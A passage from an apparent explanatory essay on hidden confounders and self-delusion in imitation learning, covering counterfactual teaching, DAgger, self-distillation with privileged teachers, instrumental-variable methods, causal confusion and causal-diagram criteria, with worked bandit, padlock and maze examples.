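2. Have the model give a probability for each action the expert might take, and sample the model's own action from these probabilities.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take at this point. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
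4. Discard the expert's action and continue the game from the model's action.
5. Have the model predict the result of its action, and score the prediction against what really happens. Then return to step 2 until the game ends.

Ortega and colleagues call step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the loss depends on an action the expert would have taken but didn't. They call step 5 factual teaching. Training penalizes the model only for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action the model took.

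Take the earlier five-armed bandit, in which the expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and that arm pays out 75 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the others. Suppose that a game opens with a losing pull of Arm 3. What the expert is likely to do next depends on who made that pull:

| | Expert pulled first | Model pulled first |
|---|---|---|
| Games that open with Arm 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
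| Arm 3 is the best arm | 1,200 | 400 |
| The first pull loses | 900 | 1,300 |
| The first pull loses and Arm 3 is the best arm | 300 | 100 |
| The first pull loses and the expert would now pull Arm 3 | 240 of 900 (27%) | 180 of 1,300 (14%) |

Behaviour cloning uses games like those in the left column, so it teaches the model to pull Arm 3 again 27 per cent of the time. Counterfactual teaching uses games like those in the right column, so it teaches the model to do this 14 per cent of the time, which is the interventional probability.

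The loss function itself contains nothing about interventions. Training still moves the model toward the conditional probabilities of its data, as it did in the hospital, but the data now come from games in which the hidden task had no influence on past actions. Write θ for the task, a for the model's past actions, o for the observations and ā for the expert's answer. The probability of a training game is

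P(θ) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | earlier events) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, earlier events) × P(ā | θ, a, o)

The model acts without seeing θ, so the factors for its own actions are the same for every θ and cancel, as they did in the earlier formula for interventions. Only the observations are left as evidence about θ. Averaging the expert's answers over the resulting probabilities of θ gives P(next action | do(past actions), past observations), and this distribution minimizes the average log-loss. A real network will only approximate this distribution, and only for histories that appear often enough in training.

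The sampled action also affects the rest of the game. If gradients could pass through it, training might change the model's current actions to make the expert's later answers easier to predict. Ortega and colleagues therefore block gradients at the sampled action, so that each loss trains only the prediction it scores.

Applying this to conversation is harder. The user's words are observations and the model's are interventions, but nobody knows in advance who will write which words, so the network would have to learn what each word implies in both roles. With two possible words at each of three positions, there are 4³ = 64 histories to learn instead of 2³ = 8.

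The method's main drawback is that it needs an expert who knows the hidden task and is available to respond to any situation the model's actions lead to.

### DAgger

An older algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has almost the same loop. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger first trains a model on an expert's demonstrations. The model then acts, the expert labels each situation the model reaches with the right action, and the algorithm adds these labels to the data and trains the model again. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, Super Mario Bros. and a kart-racing game.

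DAgger is meant to deal with drift. A model that makes one small mistake may end up in a situation the expert never got into, where it is more likely to make another. The expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in familiar situations. For a model that errs once in 1,000 familiar steps, that is 10 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if its error rate stayed the same throughout. If the expert could quickly recover from any mistake the model makes, the upper limit that DAgger guarantees on expected mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

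Ortega and colleagues point out that drift matters less as the model gets better at predicting the expert, and would vanish if its predictions were exact. Hidden causes produce an error even when the predictions are exact, however large the model and its data set.

DAgger also keeps the original demonstrations, in which an expert who knew the task chose the actions. If the model sees past actions as well as the current situation, it still learns from these demonstrations to treat actions as evidence about the task. Combining the two columns of the bandit table gives a 19 per cent chance of pulling Arm 3 again. After nine equal rounds of the model's own games, the chance falls to 15 per cent, close to the correct 14. Games from earlier versions of the model do no harm, because those versions did not know the task either.

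Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that, under log-loss, counterfactual teaching is equivalent to forward training. Forward training trains a separate policy for each time step on the situations that the earlier policies lead to. Ross and colleagues considered it impractical for long tasks because it requires as many policies as there are steps. A sequence model can use one network for every time step.

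### A sharp tipping point

Engineers had seen the symptoms of self-delusion in driving models long before anyone linked them to hidden causes. A model given a record of its own recent actions would often repeat the last one, whether it was steering, braking or accelerating. Swamy and colleagues call this latching.

One experiment used a five-armed bandit to compare a learner that treats its own pulls as interventions with one that treats them as evidence. Feedback after each pull indicates whether the arm was the right one, but is sometimes wrong. Both learners used exactly calculated predictions instead of a trained network, and each ran for 2,000 pulls. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions eventually matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. For the other learner, a slight change in how often the feedback or the expert was wrong could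 determine whether it matched the expert or repeated its first choice forever.

Suppose the expert picks the right arm 60 per cent of the time, and the learner is almost certain of a wrong arm. The learner then stops recovering from its mistake once the feedback is wrong more than about 14 per cent of the time. Each round, the learner's own pulls raise the odds of the wrong arm over the right one, and the feedback lowers them. If the feedback is wrong 12 per cent of the time, these odds typically shrink by about 15 per cent a round, so the learner recovers. If it is wrong 16 per cent of the time, they typically grow by about 11 per cent a round, and the delusion sustains itself.

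Swamy and colleagues also proved bounds on how far a learner's long-run average reward can fall below the expert's. For a learner that trains on its own actions and can query an expert, the bound depends on the errors it still makes after a long time, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from one. For a learner trained only on the expert's actions, the bound is the sum of all its errors, including the early ones it could not have avoided. Guaranteeing that a learner matches the expert also requires the history to eventually reveal the hidden context. These results don't help in a game that ends when the player opens the wrong box.

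In a further experiment, networks learned to control a simulated running animal by imitating an expert. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Behaviour cloning got worse when the learner could see the last five steps, although they contained useful information. DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

### Histories made by someone who doesn't know the task

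A model can also learn to treat actions as interventions without acting during training. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), each training example contains a history of actions and rewards from some task, a current situation, and the best action in that situation. The model, called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the best action from the history and the situation. In a new task, it starts with an empty history and fills it with its own actions and their results, while its weights stay fixed.

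A model can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if a program chose the actions in its training histories at random or by learning from the rewards. Such actions contain no private information about the task, so conditioning on them is the same as intervening, and the model never learns to treat them as evidence. Lee and colleagues call these histories compliant. They proved that, with ideal training, all compliant sources covering the same histories produce the same model, and that a slightly modified version of the model acts exactly like posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling.

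In five-armed bandits, the model explored as effectively as standard exploration algorithms, although nobody had trained it to explore. In Dark Room, where the model has to find an invisible goal on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers tested it on 20 goals it had not seen in training. Given histories of random wandering, which had earned an average of 1.1 points, it earned 61.5.

The method needs many training tasks with known best actions. Labels from an agent trained on each task with reinforcement learning worked almost as well as perfect labels. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) extends the approach to histories that contain preferences instead of rewards.

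Lee and colleagues also trained a version on histories that included extra pulls of the best arm, as if an expert had made some of the choices. This version outperformed the original when the test histories also contained expert choices, because a frequently pulled arm was more likely to be good. But if the model chose the arms itself, it would presumably treat its own frequent pulls of an arm as evidence that the arm was good.

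### Inferring what the expert knew

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where a model has recordings of an expert who is no longer available to answer questions, but can still practise in the real environment or a simulator. In the paper's example, a driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down on icy days. A car that learns from such drivers without access to the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

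The method separates learning about the environment from learning about the expert. The model first explores, and one network learns to estimate the hidden condition from how the environment responds, for example how far the car slides when it brakes. The exploring model doesn't know the hidden condition, so the network can't learn to infer the condition from the model's actions alone. The trained network then estimates the hidden condition in each of the expert's recordings, and a second network learns what the expert does under each condition. When the model acts on its own, it alternates between updating its estimate and acting as the expert would if the estimate were right.

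In Ortega and colleagues' bandit, behaviour cloning closely matched the conditional formula and Vuorio and colleagues' method closely matched the interventional one. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three control tasks. In a lunar landing game, two of the controls were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. The other tasks involved a running animal with a hidden target speed and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. Their method clearly beat behaviour cloning in all three tasks and matched DAgger in all but the robot task, where the robot could set off in the wrong direction before it had enough information and DAgger's expert could teach it how to recover.

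They compared this with generative adversarial imitation learning, which also trains in the environment without querying the expert. It did better than behaviour cloning in the landing game but worse in the other two tasks.

Vuorio and colleagues generated as many new demonstrations as training required, so these results don't show how well the method works with only a small set. The method also assumes that the hidden condition stays the same throughout each attempt, whereas a real road may be icy only under the bridges.

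### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues used no expert help after the initial recordings. They built a game in which a padlock with 15 switches opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the recordings knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves.

A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learned that the padlock opened once an expert had finished flipping switches. When it played by itself, it flipped some of the last five switches more or less at random and then predicted success.

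The researchers then had the model play, marked each game as a success or failure, and trained it further on the results. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted chance that the padlock would open and the true chance.

| | Delusion | Games in which the padlock opened |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| After further training on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
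| Trained only on games with random moves | not reported | 0.05% |

A model that is certain the padlock will open, when the true chance is one in four, has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it put the chance at 53 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.18.

Retraining works because the model chose its moves without access to the code. In its own games, moves and code are independent, so the share of attempts that succeed after a given move is that move's interventional success rate. In the box game, a retrained model would find a frog in half the boxes it opened and learn to give a prize a probability of one half. Training doesn't require revealing the hidden fact, but the fact must be drawn again for each game, and the training data must include the real result.

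Accounting for possible failure did not give the model the code. The last five switches have 32 combinations, so a success rate of 17 per cent is equivalent to trying five or six. The improvement from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent may be due to chance. The unrounded percentages are consistent with a test of 10,240 games per model, which would give the difference a standard error of about half a percentage point.

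### From the padlock to language models

The padlock example shows why it might help to train a language model first on text by people and then on its own attempts. The model learned the ten fixed digits from the experts' games, and would rarely have found them by playing at random. Training on its own games then corrected its false confidence. Douglas and colleagues suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning after pretraining improves models.

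The comparison with random moves does not show that reinforcement learning would fail without pretraining. The third model trained for as many steps as the other stages combined, but a reinforcement learner would have changed its moves as it learned which ones worked.

A padlock also gives unmistakable feedback, whereas a person rating a language model's answers can be mistaken. If the model wrongly names Maxwell as the author of a paper and the rater doesn't know better, the model may be rewarded for defending the guess. The padlock model was also trained to predict success and failure, while reinforcement learning can make rewarded actions more likely without teaching a model to predict results. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step for their experiments. The padlock experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but we won't know how much it matters in practice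 until someone measures delusion in a full-scale language model before and after reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear when an informed expert is worth having. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared copying such an expert with reinforcement learning that used no hidden information, on simulated walking and running tasks. The better method depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. The best expert to copy was not always the one trained for the exact target environment, and adding noise to the expert's movements during its training could help.

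### A teacher who has seen the solution

In mathematics, the hidden information can be a worked solution, and a copy of the model can replace the expert. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a language model writes an answer given only the question. A copy that is also given a correct solution then computes its own probabilities for each next word of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. On several mathematics benchmarks, this method used fewer tokens than reinforcement learning and gave better results than training on text the model had not written.

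*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a training loop with the same form as counterfactual teaching. The model writes the text so far, and the hidden information affects only the teacher's probabilities. The loop's purpose was to get detailed feedback without a larger teacher model, not to cure self-delusion.

The mathematics is also similar. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student that cannot see the hidden information minimizes the usual loss by matching the teacher's action probabilities, averaged over the possible values of the hidden information. The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information. In the box game, the teacher knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so the best the student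 can do is give each box a probability of 1/2. This leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

That average is exactly right for predicting where the prize is, but an average of what different informed teachers would write may be of little use for solving a problem. In the same paper, a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued its own failed attempts from partway through. It reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time if it could see the reference solution and 37 per cent if it couldn't. When the attempt had been going well, seeing the solution raised its success rate by only 4 percentage points. The gap between what the teacher and the student know is therefore largest where the student most needs help, and training there can leave the student more uncertain.

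*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) goes further and argues that the objective is ill-posed, because the loss the student can't remove corrupts training and causes the teacher's hidden information to leak into the student. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), instead attributes the problem to the kind of information the teacher receives. The more that information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it, so feedback about an error is safer than a full answer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines the teacher's probabilities with a reward for completing the task, so the student can be rewarded for departing from the teacher when copying doesn't work.

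### When a choice should count

*PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher that always succeeds at a task can still teach a student nothing. The task is to write a string of T binary digits that are all the same. A student who picks each digit by coin toss succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or one time in 512 for ten digits. The teacher has seen the last digit of the student's complete attempt and would write that digit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the digits the student has written before any given position don't help predict that last digit. Averaged over its possible values, the teacher's advice is therefore to toss a coin, which the student already does.

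Behaviour cloning would have solved this task. Half of the teacher's own strings are all zeros and half are all ones, so a model trained on them would pick the first digit at random and then repeat it. It would treat its own first digit as evidence of what the teacher had in mind. The same inference misleads a player in the box game, but it does no harm here because either digit is acceptable as long as the others match.

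Language models face both kinds of task. When a model guesses who wrote a paper, the guess doesn't change who wrote it. When it writes a detective story and puts the stolen necklace in the butler's room, it can continue as if the author had planned for the butler to be guilty, because there is no other fact about who stole it. If an author with a culprit already in mind taught the model counterfactually and never adapted the plan to the model's text, the model would learn to ignore its own clues and might name a different culprit in each chapter.

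## What can be done when only recorded demonstrations are available?

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to any situation the model gets into, and the padlock model needed a padlock to practise on. Sometimes neither is available. A hospital may have years of records from doctors who have since retired, and nobody would let an untrained model practise on its patients. Ortega and colleagues considered the case where only recordings are available and concluded that they are not enough in general.

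Suppose we try counterfactual teaching with a recording in place of the expert. In one recorded game of the five-armed bandit, the expert first pulled Arm 1. The model predicts the first pull, and we score its prediction against Arm 1 as usual. The model then pulls an arm itself, say Arm 3. The recording doesn't show whether Arm 3 would have paid out in that game, or what the expert would have done next.

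We could switch to another recording that starts with Arm 3, but it may come from a game with a different best arm. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60 per cent of such recordings but in only 20 per cent of games where the model picks it, so training on them would teach the model to treat its own pull as evidence that Arm 3 is best. More data would not help, because even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of pulls and payouts, those starting with Arm 3 would still come mostly from games where it was the best arm.

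Ortega and colleagues conclude that we have to add assumptions about the hidden cause, but leave open how to build them into training. For the bandit, suitable assumptions are easy to find. Suppose one of the five arms is best throughout each game, each pull depends only on which arm is best, and each payout depends only on which arm is best and which is pulled. With enough recorded games of at least three pulls each, we could work out how the expert and the machine behave for each possible best arm and apply the interventional formula, but real experts rarely behave this simply.

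### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden causes that the expert saw from noise that nobody saw. In the paper's example, airline staff set the profit margin on tickets. The staff know about seasonal demand and special events, which the records omit. The final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin.

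An imitator should try to infer the events, because the staff based their decisions partly on them. It should not reproduce the effect of the costs, which did not influence those decisions. If the costs affected only prices, their effect would average out over many records. But the costs also affect profits, which the imitator uses as an input, so it can mistake their effect on prices for a response by the staff.

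A simpler example shows the size of the problem. A pilot always tries to steer a drone straight back to its course. An old drift has left the drone one metre to the left or right, and a new gust has independently pushed it another metre left or right. The gust keeps blowing while the pilot steers, and moves the drone one more metre in the same direction as its first push.

If the drift and the gust both went right, the drone is two metres off course. The pilot steers two metres left, the gust pushes the drone one metre right, and the recorded movement is one metre left. If the drift and the gust went in opposite directions, the drone is on course, and the recorded movement averages zero. A model that clones these movements from the drone's position will therefore correct only half of any displacement.

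The old drift can be used as an instrumental variable because it affects the drone's position but is independent of the gust. When the old drift was one metre to the right, the drone was on average one metre to the right of its course, and the recorded movement was one metre to the left. Dividing the movement by the displacement gives a correction of one metre for each metre off course, which is what the pilot intended.

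### Older history as an instrument

Shao and colleagues' method, DML-IL, applies the same idea to long recordings. Write sₜ for the situation at step t, uₜ for what only the expert saw, and nₜ for noise that averages zero. The recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + nₜ

where π is the expert's policy. The imitator cannot see uₜ, so its target is the expert's average intended action given the history hₜ, which includes the current situation:

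π*(hₜ) = E[π(sₜ, uₜ) | hₜ]

Behaviour cloning instead learns

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π*(hₜ) + E[nₜ | hₜ]

The last term is generally not zero, because the noise has also affected recent situations and actions. Now assume that the noise lasts fewer than k steps, so that the history up to step t − k is independent of the current noise. Averaging over everything that could have followed this older history removes the noise term and leaves

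E[aₜ − π*(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

DML-IL trains one network to generate recent histories that could have followed an older history, then trains a second network, the policy, on the generated histories.

The derivation requires the noise to be added to the expert's action. Shao and colleagues consider this reasonable for wind acting on a drone, but not for much of healthcare. Someone must also supply k, or an upper limit for it, because it generally cannot be confirmed from the recordings. Setting k too high keeps the method valid but weakens the instrument, because older history is less predictive of the present.

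The equation alone does not determine the right policy either. In the drone example, a policy that undoes the old drift and ignores the gust also satisfies it. Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² × (cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining error in the equation, c depends on the distribution of the noise, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and δ measures how much of what the expert saw cannot be inferred from the history. If the network can learn a policy like the one that ignores the gust, ν is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

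The method still worked well in tests on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed. Only the expert could see the target speed. Trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL earned more reward than either behaviour cloning or ResiduIL, an earlier method that removes noise but does not try to infer what the expert saw. On ticket pricing, behaviour cloning did little better than acting at random, even with access to the history.

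In a further test, the noise lasted 10 steps and the researchers gave DML-IL values of k that were too low. A score of 1 matches the expert without noise, and 0 matches a random policy:

| Value of k given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah (a running robot) | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A slight underestimate did little harm to the robot but clearly hurt ticket pricing. The researchers designed the noise to meet the method's assumptions, adding it to the actions and making it vanish after exactly k steps. They also rescaled the robots' recorded positions so the history would contain clues to the target speed. The tests therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often that is the case. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient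 Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) notes that real data may not meet the strong assumptions that instruments often require.

DML-IL also doesn't remove self-delusion. Its target depends on the whole history, in which past actions count as the expert's even when the model chose them. Without noise, the target is exactly what behaviour cloning learns from the full history. In the bandit, this learned rule makes an arm look better even after it loses.

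### When an extra input makes driving worse

An imitator can also fail when the records include everything the expert acted on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model given a view of both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, while a model given only the road view has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

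Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames in every 200, and the brake light always shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. A model that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it will be right 99 per cent of the time. When the model drives the car itself, it will never brake, because the light stays off until someone brakes.

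De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. They reproduced it by adding the previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's moves in unseen recordings but lowered the score in actual play. They cite an earlier driving experiment in which a model given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than a model without them, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

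Their remedy starts from the fact that the expert's reasons must be some subset of the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They train one network to act on any of these subsets by hiding a random selection of inputs each time and indicating which ones remain. They then have to find the right subset. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide because including the brake light improves it, even though the light is not one of the expert's reasons.

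De Haan and colleagues propose two ways to choose which subset of the inputs a policy should use. One is to ask the expert what to do in situations where policies based on different subsets disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, because the answers were needed only to determine which inputs matter. The other is to try out policies based on different subsets and see which earn the most reward. Neither method works with recordings alone, although the policies learn mostly from them.

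*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. It relies on choosing the state in which a system starts, which people can usually do. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never removes an input that the expert actually used, and they tested it on balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. The method would help with existing recordings only if somebody had varied the starting states when making them.

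### Choosing inputs with a causal diagram

If we know the causal diagram, we can sometimes choose safe inputs without new experiments. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) solves the problem for a single decision. If the imitator sees, before acting, a set of variables Z that blocks every back-door path between the action and the outcome, it can match the expert's results by copying P(action | Z). The recordings don't need to include the outcome. Ordinary behaviour cloning is a special case, in which the imitator sees everything the expert acted on.

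*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with a driver who reacts to car horns. In a simplified version, each of three positions (in front, behind and to the side) has a car in it with probability 1/2. A horn sounds if the number of cars is odd, and the right action is to react exactly when it sounds. A self-driving car without a microphone can still imitate the driver perfectly if its cameras show all three positions. Without the side camera, it will be right only half the time, whatever it does.

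In the box game, the tip-off affects the expert's choice, the prize's location affects the result, and no recorded variable blocks the path between the choice and the result. The criterion therefore correctly rules out matching the expert. It also rules this out in the bandit problem, although a model that treats its own pulls as interventions can eventually learn the best arm. The criterion tests whether the imitator can match the expert's results from the start, which is more than many users need.

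A sequence of decisions is harder, because an earlier action can change what later inputs mean. An example adapted from Kumor and colleagues uses two hidden coins, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The expert sees the first coin and makes a first move equal to it. A recorded light then comes on if the two coins differ, and the expert's second move is 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. The goal, which the expert always achieves, is for the two moves to differ when the second coin is heads and match when it is tails.

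An imitator cannot see the first coin, so it must guess the first move. If it then copies the expert's response to the light, it succeeds only when its guess was right, which is half the time. No other strategy does better, because the light alone gives no information about the second coin. Yet this example meets an earlier back-door criterion for sequences of actions.

Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion avoids this mistake by working backwards from the last action. For each action, it uses the diagram as it would be if the imitator made all the later decisions. The action passes if one of two conditions holds:

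- Its chosen inputs block every back-door path between the action and the outcome.
- The action no longer affects the outcome, because of how the imitator makes its later decisions.

The first move in the coin example fails both conditions. The first coin affects the light, which affects the second move and the outcome, and the imitator sees the light too late to use it for the first move. In other cases, the second condition can make imitation possible despite an unavoidable early mistake, if later decisions depend only on inputs that the mistake doesn't affect.

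The criterion is necessary as well as sufficient. If a diagram fails it, no single policy learned from the recordings will match the expert in every world that fits both the diagram and the recordings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a reason to use a minimal set of inputs. The diagram and the observational probabilities then determine the results of any policy that uses those inputs, which is not generally true for larger sets.

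These results assume that the records are accurate. An error in a recorded input can leave a back-door path partly open, as an error in recorded severity did in the hospital. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses both such errors and hidden confounders, using a fixed set of demonstrations.

### A compass in the wind

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim tested the criterion in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that has to cross a maze in changing wind. The expert observes the ant's heading. The imitator instead gets a compass reading that depends on both the heading and the wind.

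The compass is a collider because heading and wind both affect its reading, so they become correlated once we hold that reading fixed. The heading also affects the expert's action, and the wind affects the chance of reaching the goal, so using the compass opens a path between action and outcome. The compass affects nothing else in the simulation, so the criterion excludes it.

A smaller example by Tagor and colleagues shows how this does harm. One of two routes is sheltered and succeeds 75 per cent of the time in any weather. The other is exposed and succeeds only when there is no wind. During recording the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two times in three. In calm air, the imitator's compass points to the route the expert would be facing, and in wind it points to the other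 one.

The expert took the sheltered route six times in seven when the compass pointed to it, and the exposed route three times in five when the compass pointed to that one. A model that makes the fewest errors in predicting the expert will therefore follow the compass. But in windy weather, following the compass takes the model down the exposed route two times in three, and it always fails on that route.

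| Chance of success | Wind blows 25% of the time, as in the recordings | Wind blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Imitator that ignores the compass and takes the sheltered route two times in three | 75% | 58% |
| Imitator that follows the compass | 69% | 40% |

Unlike the expert's choice, the compass follower's choice depends on the wind. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some recorded situations more weight than others cannot correct this error, because following the compass gives the best prediction in every situation.

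For the full mazes, they compared methods that used all the available inputs with causal versions that left out the misleading one. They also tested a simulated humanoid in a maze with ground tremors, where a vibration sensor took the place of the compass. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn are their new methods:

| Success rate | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Causal behaviour cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
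|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Three other methods that used every input did no better than ordinary behaviour cloning. They never succeeded with the ant and succeeded at most 2.4 per cent of the time with the humanoid.

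Causal behaviour cloning reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in the first maze, 71.2 per cent in the second and 30.8 per cent in the third. The expert's successful runs took about 300, 650 and 980 steps in these mazes. Small mistakes had more time to build up in the longer mazes, which is the problem DAgger was designed to address. But the third maze also used a different robot, with 21 controls instead of 8, so task length may not explain the whole decline. The expert nearly always failed in the fourth maze, so that maze was a poor test of imitation.

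The new methods averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. Over the four mazes, the expert succeeded 46 per cent of the time, Causal SQIL 42 per cent and Causal IQ-Learn 41 per cent. But both methods practised in the simulator for up to two million steps. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each recorded expert step and 0 for each of its own, and learns to act in ways that lead back to the expert's behaviour. Only the two versions of behaviour cloning learned from recordings alone, so the 90 per cent figure does not show how well a model can learn from recordings without practice.

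### Who draws the diagram?

The ordinary methods failed almost completely in part because Tagor and colleagues tested them under a different wind pattern from the one used in training. During training, the methods they tracked earned similar rewards with and without the compass, so testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

They also varied how strongly the wind distorted the compass. In the medium maze, behaviour cloning with the compass succeeded 48 per cent of the time when the distortion was at 15 per cent of its full strength, 31 per cent at half strength, and never at 85 per cent. Without the compass, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at every level. At the lowest distortion, GAIL, another method, did slightly better with the compass than without it, at 80.5 against 76.6 per cent. A compass that is mostly right provides useful information, but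 the recordings can't be used to tell how much the wind will distort it later.

Applying the full criterion to 2,000 steps took about four hours and produced ever longer lists of inputs. For long tasks, Tagor and colleagues added the assumption that hidden influences last only a few steps, which let them apply the criterion to a short window and reduced the calculation to seconds. They proved that this is valid if the assumption holds and the causal structure stays the same at every step. A hidden goal that lasts for the whole task, like the best arm in the bandit, would violate this assumption.

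Using the method also requires knowing the causal diagram in advance. Tagor and colleagues knew theirs because they designed the simulation, including the compass and the wind. The ant still did not fully meet the criterion for matching the expert, because its heading was hidden. They argue that its position, joint angles and speed contained enough information for a good approximation, and the results with the ant support this.

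On a real robot, engineers would have to work out the diagram from what they know about each sensor, and a missing arrow could lead them to choose the wrong inputs. For example, if the expert had steered by the compass, leaving it out of the inputs would remove information the expert acted on. Engineers cannot tell from a correlation between compass readings and steering alone whether the expert used the compass or knew which way the robot was facing by other means.

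## Can a transformer learn to estimate the effect of an intervention?

Several groups are trying to estimate the effects of interventions without a causal diagram. They generate millions of small simulated causal systems and train a transformer to predict the results of interventions in each system from its observational data alone. They hope the transformer will then do the same for real data whose causal diagram is unknown.

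The approach builds on prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. A PFN takes a whole table of data as input, much as a language model takes a prompt, and predicts missing entries without further training. The best-known example, TabPFN, learned from synthetic tables and predicts well on real ones.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained such a network on interventions. Each round of training has four steps:

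1. Draw a random structural causal model with up to ten variables. Each variable is a simple function of its causes, plus noise.
2. Generate between 10 and 2,200 rows of observational data from the model.
3. Simulate new individuals from the same model, set their treatment from outside, and compute their outcomes.
4. Give the network the observational data and a new individual's characteristics and treatment, and score its prediction of the outcome by log-loss.

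Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer was given data about each causal model that included labelled interventions. Do-PFN is given only a table of observational data, and interventions appear only in the answers its predictions are scored against during training. Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card.

### An average over possible worlds

Suppose the simulator produces only the first two hospitals, equally often. The network receives records that are identical for both hospitals and has to predict whether a new patient will recover if someone assigns the drug. The probability of recovery is 0.70 at the first hospital and 0.58 at the second. Over many rounds, 64 per cent of these patients recover, so log-loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.64.

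In general, write ψ for a causal model and D for the observational data. A perfectly trained network would output

P(r | do(t), D) = Σ_ψ P(r | do(t), ψ) × P(ψ | D)

with

P(ψ | D) ∝ P(ψ) × P(D | ψ)

P(ψ) is the prior, meaning how often the simulator produces that model. The network therefore averages over causal models, giving more weight to those that are common in the simulator and fit the data well. The two hospitals fit the records equally well, so only the prior can separate them:

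| Share of simulated worlds like the first hospital | Predicted recovery with the drug | Predicted recovery without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| Half | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Three quarters | 0.67 | 0.63 | +0.04 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

The network favours the drug only if more than 58 per cent of the simulated worlds are like the first hospital.

Robertson and colleagues proved that their training brings the network's predictions as close as possible to the true results of interventions, on average over the simulated worlds. They stress that this does not mean every causal effect can be estimated.

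### Does the output stay wide?

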